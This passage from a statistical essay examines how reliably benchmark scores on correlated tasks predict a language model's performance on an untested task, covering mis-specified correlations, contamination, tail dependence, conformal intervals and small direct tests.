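Because the tasks are interchangeable, the best forecast gives all the results equal weight, so it depends only on their average $m$. With $k$ tested tasks,

$$\text{Var}(m) = \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}, \qquad \text{Cov}(\theta_{\text{new}}, m) = r.$$

Treating $m$ as the reading in the two-task formulas gives the posterior mean for the new task and the variance already stated for exchangeable tasks:

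$$\text{mean} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}\,m, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{kr^2}{1+(k-1)r} = (1-r)\left(1 + \frac{r}{1+(k-1)r}\right).$$

The last bracket is greater than 1 for any positive $r$, so the variance stays above $1-r$ however many tasks the evaluator tests. This lower limit is the part of the variance specific to each task, and the remaining $r$ is shared by all tasks. At $r = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.60 after one tested task and 0.47 after ten, and testing more tasks cannot bring it below 0.45.

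### Assuming too much correlation, or too little

Suppose the evaluator assumes 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.4. The forecast is $bm$ with $b = 8/8.2 = 0.976$, and the variance of its real error is

$$1 - 2b(0.4) + b^2\,\frac{1 + 9(0.4)}{10} = 0.657.$$

The error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.81, but the evaluator reports 0.47. The evaluator's 95% interval extends 0.92 on each side of the prediction and contains the true score only 74% of the time.

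| Assumed correlation | True correlation | Reported standard deviation | Real standard deviation | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 99.9% |

The last row shows the reverse mistake. The interval almost always contains the true value, but it is 1.7 times as wide as it needs to be, so the evaluator may run unnecessary tests or hold back a model that is good enough.

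Whether the assumed correlation is too high or too low, the forecast is nearly as accurate as it could be. With the right correlation of 0.4, the error would have been 0.808 instead of 0.811. Almost all of the harm is to the stated margin of error. Most of the studies described earlier report only the size of their forecasting errors, so they can't show whether their correlations were right.

An evaluator can often detect a wrong correlation from the ten results. If the correlation is $r$, the variance among the ten scores should be about $1-r$, so an evaluator who assumes 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.4 expects a variance of 0.2 but will typically see 0.6. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference more than three quarters of the time.

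That warning disappears if the mistake concerns only the new task. Suppose the ten tested tasks really do have correlations of 0.8 with each other, but each has a correlation of only $c = 0.4$ with the eleventh. The ten scores then look just as the evaluator expected. The variance of the real error is

$$1 - b\,(2c - r),$$

which equals exactly 1 here. The evaluator would have done as well by ignoring all ten results, and the interval covers only 64%. In general, the forecast beats the prior mean only if the true correlation with the target is more than half the assumed one. Below that point the result is negative transfer, which ProEval's estimates for unusual models also showed.

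### No correlation is cautious for every claim

Whether a low correlation is the cautious choice depends on the claim. Suppose the ten scores average 1.5 above expectation, and the developer wants to claim that the model will also succeed more than half the time on the eleventh task. At $r = 0.8$, the chance that it won't is 0.09%. At $r = 0.4$, the chance is 5.3%, about sixty times as large, so the low value is the cautious choice for this claim.

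Now suppose the developer used a new training method and wants to claim that models trained with it will beat expectations on average. The part of the score that all ten tasks share may just be good luck in this one model, and averaging the ten scores doesn't remove it. The standard error of the average is 0.91 if $r = 0.8$, 0.68 if $r = 0.4$ and 0.32 if the tasks are independent. If the method had no effect, the average would still be at least 1.5 above or below expectation about 10% of the time at $r = 0.8$, 3% at $r = 0.4$ and twice in a million at $r = 0$, so assuming a high correlation is the cautious choice for this claim. At a correlation of 0.8, ten tasks give only as much information as 1.2 independent ones, for the same reason that repeated runs of one variant add little to a clean safety test.

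Software reliability researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures could lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that in other cases the independence assumption has little or no effect, and recommends judging case by case. It also finds that a system with no observed failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes would also occur if each outcome merely repeated the last, whereas a failure among successes shows that outcomes vary.

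### Correlations from a handful of models

An evaluator usually estimates $r$ from other models' scores, and rarely has many models to use. The standard interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which is roughly normal with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. An observed correlation of 0.8 gives $z = 1.10$. With ten models the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval is 0.36 to 1.84 for $z$, or about 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation.

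Every value in the coverage table except 0.2 is inside that range. In the eleven-task case, the correct standard deviation could be from 0.23 to 0.85. Testing 15 models would narrow the correlation's interval to 0.49–0.93. Raising the lower end to 0.7 would take about 75 models.

Published estimates are about this uncertain. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each benchmark's ranking agreed with those of the other four in its subject group. Resampling the models gave 95% intervals that were typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide. For MMLU-Pro, the average agreement was 0.59, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.85. If scores are jointly normal, those values of $\tau$ correspond to an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with an interval from 0.32 to 0.97, almost the same as in the ten-model calculation.

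The true uncertainty is probably greater because resampling treats the 11 models as unrelated, when nine are versions of Qwen or were built on it. The models also range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so differences in size may account for much of the agreement.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when measuring agreement between benchmarks. Its researchers used 15, which they consider enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. That may be enough to tell whether two tests are related at all, but a forecast requires distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4, and a sample of 15 models is barely large enough for that.

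### Training on the tested tasks

Even a precisely estimated correlation reflects how past models were trained, and it may not hold for a new model that a developer trains specifically on the tested tasks. Suppose such training raises the model's scores on all ten tested tasks by 1 unit of log-odds and leaves the eleventh task's score unchanged. An evaluator who correctly believes that $r = 0.8$ for ordinary models will then forecast the eleventh score 0.98 too high on average, and the 95% interval will contain the true score only 45% of the time. Testing more tasks that the developer also trained on wouldn't help, and neither would checking the spread of the ten scores, because they all rose by the same amount.

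*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests this on programming. It examines seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing software issues, in the style of the benchmark SWE-bench. The training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. The paper uses four other programming tests to compare each model with the one it was built from. Three of these tests use code from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so any real improvement should have appeared there.

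Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing a missing function from its description, but six got worse at completing a half-written function and six got worse at repairing a broken one. Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on each Django task separately. These models always improved on the task they had trained on, but their scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

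Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. Part of the decline also came from models no longer following the required format. The SWE-bench scores came from agents with tools, while the researchers ran their own tests without tools, so those tests couldn't detect improvements in tool use. Even so, the results rule out a clear gain on all four tests, which is what someone would have forecast from the usual correlation between programming benchmarks.

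Training for one benchmark doesn't always weaken its correlation with others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting training data to resemble one benchmark at a time. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, also raised scores on other knowledge tests. Targeting Winogrande, a language test, raised scores on another language test but lowered them on MMLU, a knowledge test. Targeting all ten benchmarks at once avoided these trade-offs, so the problem may be smaller for leading models, whose developers train on many kinds of task. However, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that mixtures of training data that raise scores on one benchmark often lower them on others, even in the same category.

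Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one in the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

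Researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to measure the effect of contamination. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. At a more realistic rate of contamination, the model scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than a model trained on no duplicates. An evaluator who checked forecasts against secret questions held back from the same benchmark would therefore have found nothing wrong.

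Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the correlation broke, because Olmo 3 scored 28% there, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, and might not have been able to show a gain. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems did raise accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Evaluators therefore can't discount all contaminated scores by the same amount.

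More recent models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports scores on 89 programming tasks before and after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, since both models lost a similar amount. Stronger evidence comes from a music task that asked for harmony in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although the instructions contained none of them.

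The same researchers found that some models without chat training could write out test questions and answers that weren't in their input. When they counted every such question as wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. That adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them. The true ranking and any correlation calculated from the original scores are therefore uncertain.

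Contests also put pressure on entrants to train for the published tasks. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes a contest to fine-tune language models efficiently, in which entrants' results on the published tasks had correlations of only −0.08 and 0.18 with their results on hidden ones. The published scores were therefore nearly useless for predicting the hidden ones. The organisers couldn't tell whether entrants had trained too narrowly or the hidden tasks required different skills.

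### Extreme results that occur together

Two distributions with the same correlation can differ a lot in the extremes, because a correlation summarizes the whole range of scores. Under a normal distribution with $r = 0.8$, a model whose score on one task is in the worst 1% has about a 38% chance of being in the worst 1% on the other. That chance falls towards zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme, whereas under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation it levels off at about 54%. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) demonstrates the difference on artificial data and notes that looking at each variable separately can't reveal it. An evaluator who assumes the wrong distribution could therefore underestimate how often a model will fail badly at several tasks at once.

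The best recent evidence compares many models on the same questions instead of one model on many tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A normal dependence structure fitted to every pair of models predicted about eight (2.3%). A version that allowed for more joint extremes did no better, so the paper attributes the gap to a common cause that pairwise correlations can't represent. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, practically no question defeated every model, perhaps because a few of 67 models will guess right.

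If tasks behave in the same way, replacing the normal distribution with another standard one won't be enough. An evaluator would have to identify any single event that could ruin performance on many tasks, such as a tool that stops working or an unfamiliar input format, and give that event its own probability.

Another advantage of a t-distribution is that its margin of error for the eleventh task grows if the tested scores are more scattered than the evaluator expected. With three degrees of freedom, an assumed correlation of 0.8 and a true one of 0.4, the typical reported standard deviation would be about 0.75, close to the real error, instead of 0.47. If 0.8 were right, the reported figure would stay near 0.47. This correction depends on unexpected scatter in the ten tested scores, so it doesn't help if only their correlation with the eleventh task is weaker than assumed.

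### Reporting a range of correlations

The easiest remedy is to repeat the calculation with several correlations and publish all the results. The following table shows them for ten scores that average 1.5 above expectation.

| Correlation | Forecast success rate | 95% range | Chance of a success rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | 32% to 95% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 43% to 95% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 53% to 94% | 1.7% |
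| 0.8 | 81% | 63% to 92% | 0.09% |

The forecast barely changes, but the risk changes more than a hundredfold. It is often more useful to calculate how high the correlation must be for the claim to hold. Here the developer can be 95% confident of a success rate above 50% if the correlation is at least 0.41, and 99% confident if it is at least 0.66. A correlation of 0.8 estimated from ten models isn't enough to establish either claim, because its confidence interval extends down to 0.34.

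This approach assumes that the true correlation lies in the range and that the rest of the setup is right. The table varies a single correlation shared by all pairs of tasks. If the correlation between the tested tasks and the target is the least certain, the evaluator should vary it separately.

### Discounting borrowed evidence

Another option is to use the related results but give them less weight. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a method called Bayes@N that can use an older version of a model as evidence about a newer one. Suppose the old version succeeded on $s_0$ of $D$ attempts at a question and the new version on $s$ of $N$. The estimated success rate for the new version is

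$$\frac{1 + s_0 + s}{2 + D + N}.$$

Each old attempt counts as much as a new one, so the evaluator controls how much the old results count by choosing how many old attempts to include. If the old version succeeded on all 16 attempts and the new one failed on all four, the estimate is 17/22, or 77%. With only two of the old attempts included, it would be 3/8, or 38%.

Hariri and colleagues tested this on eight simulated models, each represented by 30 biased coins. They altered each model slightly, then used up to 16 old attempts per question to help rank the new versions, and repeated this 50,000 times. With few new attempts, the old results made the ranking more accurate. But as new attempts accumulated, using 16 old attempts made the ranking less accurate than using none, because the old results kept pulling the estimates towards the old order. The researchers leave advice on choosing $D$,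 the number of old attempts per question, to future work.

The simulation shows the trade-off but doesn't establish how much to discount old results. In each altered model, the researchers drew new success rates for all 30 questions, so an old result on a question was informative only about the model's general level. A real update probably leaves many questions about as hard as before, which would justify a larger $D$, but it could also break one specific skill, which would justify a smaller $D$. The experiment also measured only rankings, not whether the stated margins of error were right.

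In the eleven-task case, an evaluator might discount the ten results by giving them half the weight that a correlation of 0.8 implies. If the true correlation with the target is only 0.4, the discount reduces the typical error from 1.00 to 0.90. If the true correlation is 0.8, it raises the error from 0.47 to 0.64. The discount therefore adds more error in the second case than it removes in the first, and its greater benefit is that an evaluator who discounts also reports a wider margin. A mixture prior, like those used in clinical trials, can adjust the discount automatically, but only after results on the target come in.

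### Leaving out whole families of tasks

An evaluator can also test the assumed correlation by hiding some results and predicting them from the others. If the true correlation among all the tasks is 0.4 and the evaluator assumes 0.8, predicting each of the ten scores from the other nine gives intervals that contain the hidden score 74% of the time, the same rate as for the eleventh task. The check can therefore detect the wrong correlation, although ten predictions give only a rough estimate of coverage.

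Checking the intervals by hiding one tested score at a time fails if the ten tested tasks resemble each other more than they resemble the target. For example, if the ten have correlations of 0.8 with each other but 0.4 with the target, the hidden scores would fall inside their intervals 95% of the time, while the target's score would fall inside its interval only 64% of the time. Hiding a whole family at once, such as every mathematics task, is a better test of how well the method predicts a new kind of task, but it assumes that the target differs from the tested families about as much as they differ from each other.

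There are usually few families to hide. With five families and one prediction error for each, the true typical error could be 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one. The results may also depend heavily on a single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time from their comparison of AI agents and found that the precision of individual rankings depended on including at least one highly informative benchmark. If the check removes that benchmark, the prediction errors may be larger than they would be in practice.

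### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, which BenchPress uses for its intervals, turns past errors into a margin without assuming a normal distribution or a correct correlation. An evaluator collects $n$ forecasts for scores that later became known, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses one of the largest as the margin. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applies the method to grades from language models, gives the position of that error as $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ for an error rate of $\alpha$.

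If the new error is exchangeable with the $n$ old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the errors are sorted by size, so the probability that it is no larger than the $j$-th smallest old error is at least $j/(n+1)$. A bad forecast produces large past errors and so a wide interval, but the coverage is still right.

By the same formula, using the largest of ten past errors as the margin gives coverage of at least 10/11, or about 91%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with a finite margin takes at least 19 past errors. The guarantee is an average over all the tasks that might come up, so an interval can be too wide for easy tasks and too narrow for hard ones.

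One common refinement, described in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), is to calculate a separate margin for each group of tasks, which gives harder groups wider intervals. This requires past errors from the group, which a new domain doesn't have. Another, used in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) and BenchPress, is to scale each margin to the forecast's estimated error. In the *Eval Pipeline* paper, randomly flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of an input's features widened the 90% intervals, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. But the altered inputs were artificial and had no true outcomes, so the test couldn't show whether the intervals were wide enough.

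Both refinements still assume exchangeability. If the past errors come from tasks that are closely linked and the target is not, a conformal interval will be too narrow for the same reason as the normal one. The guarantee also fails if a developer has trained on the tasks that supplied the past errors.

### A few direct tests

Testing the target task directly requires the weakest assumptions. The evaluator has to assume that the questions are a fair sample of the task, but not that the task correlates with any other. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* includes budgets of one and eight questions per task, which suggests that some researchers have direct tests this small in mind.

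If the success rate is near 80% and the correlation is 0.8, an evaluator learns as much about performance on the eleventh task from about 22 of its questions as from complete results on the other ten tasks. If the correlation is 0.4, roughly four questions are enough, though the normal approximation is crude for so few.

Results from correlated tasks can make an estimate worse once direct results are available. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 questions about the eleventh task, which gives a standard error of about 0.56, and combines the result with the forecast from the other ten. The true correlation with the target is again 0.4.

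| How the evaluator uses the ten other tasks | Typical real error after 20 direct questions |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.49 |
| Uses the correct correlation of 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Assumes a correlation of 0.8 | 0.63 |

Before the direct test, assuming a correlation of 0.8 was no worse than ignoring the ten tasks. After the test it is clearly worse, because the evaluator gives a poor forecast more weight than 20 relevant answers. The 95% interval also contains the true value only 74% of the time. If the correlation had been 0.8, the error would have been 0.36, so an evaluator who ignores the other tasks loses accuracy when the assumption holds.

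The direct result usually won't reveal that the correlation is wrong. With 20 questions, the gap between forecast and result would be large enough to reject the assumed correlation of 0.8 only about 21% of the time. Unlimited questions would raise this only to 36%, because one target task gives only one forecasting error. To find out whether the correlation holds for tasks of this kind, the evaluator would need direct results on several of them.
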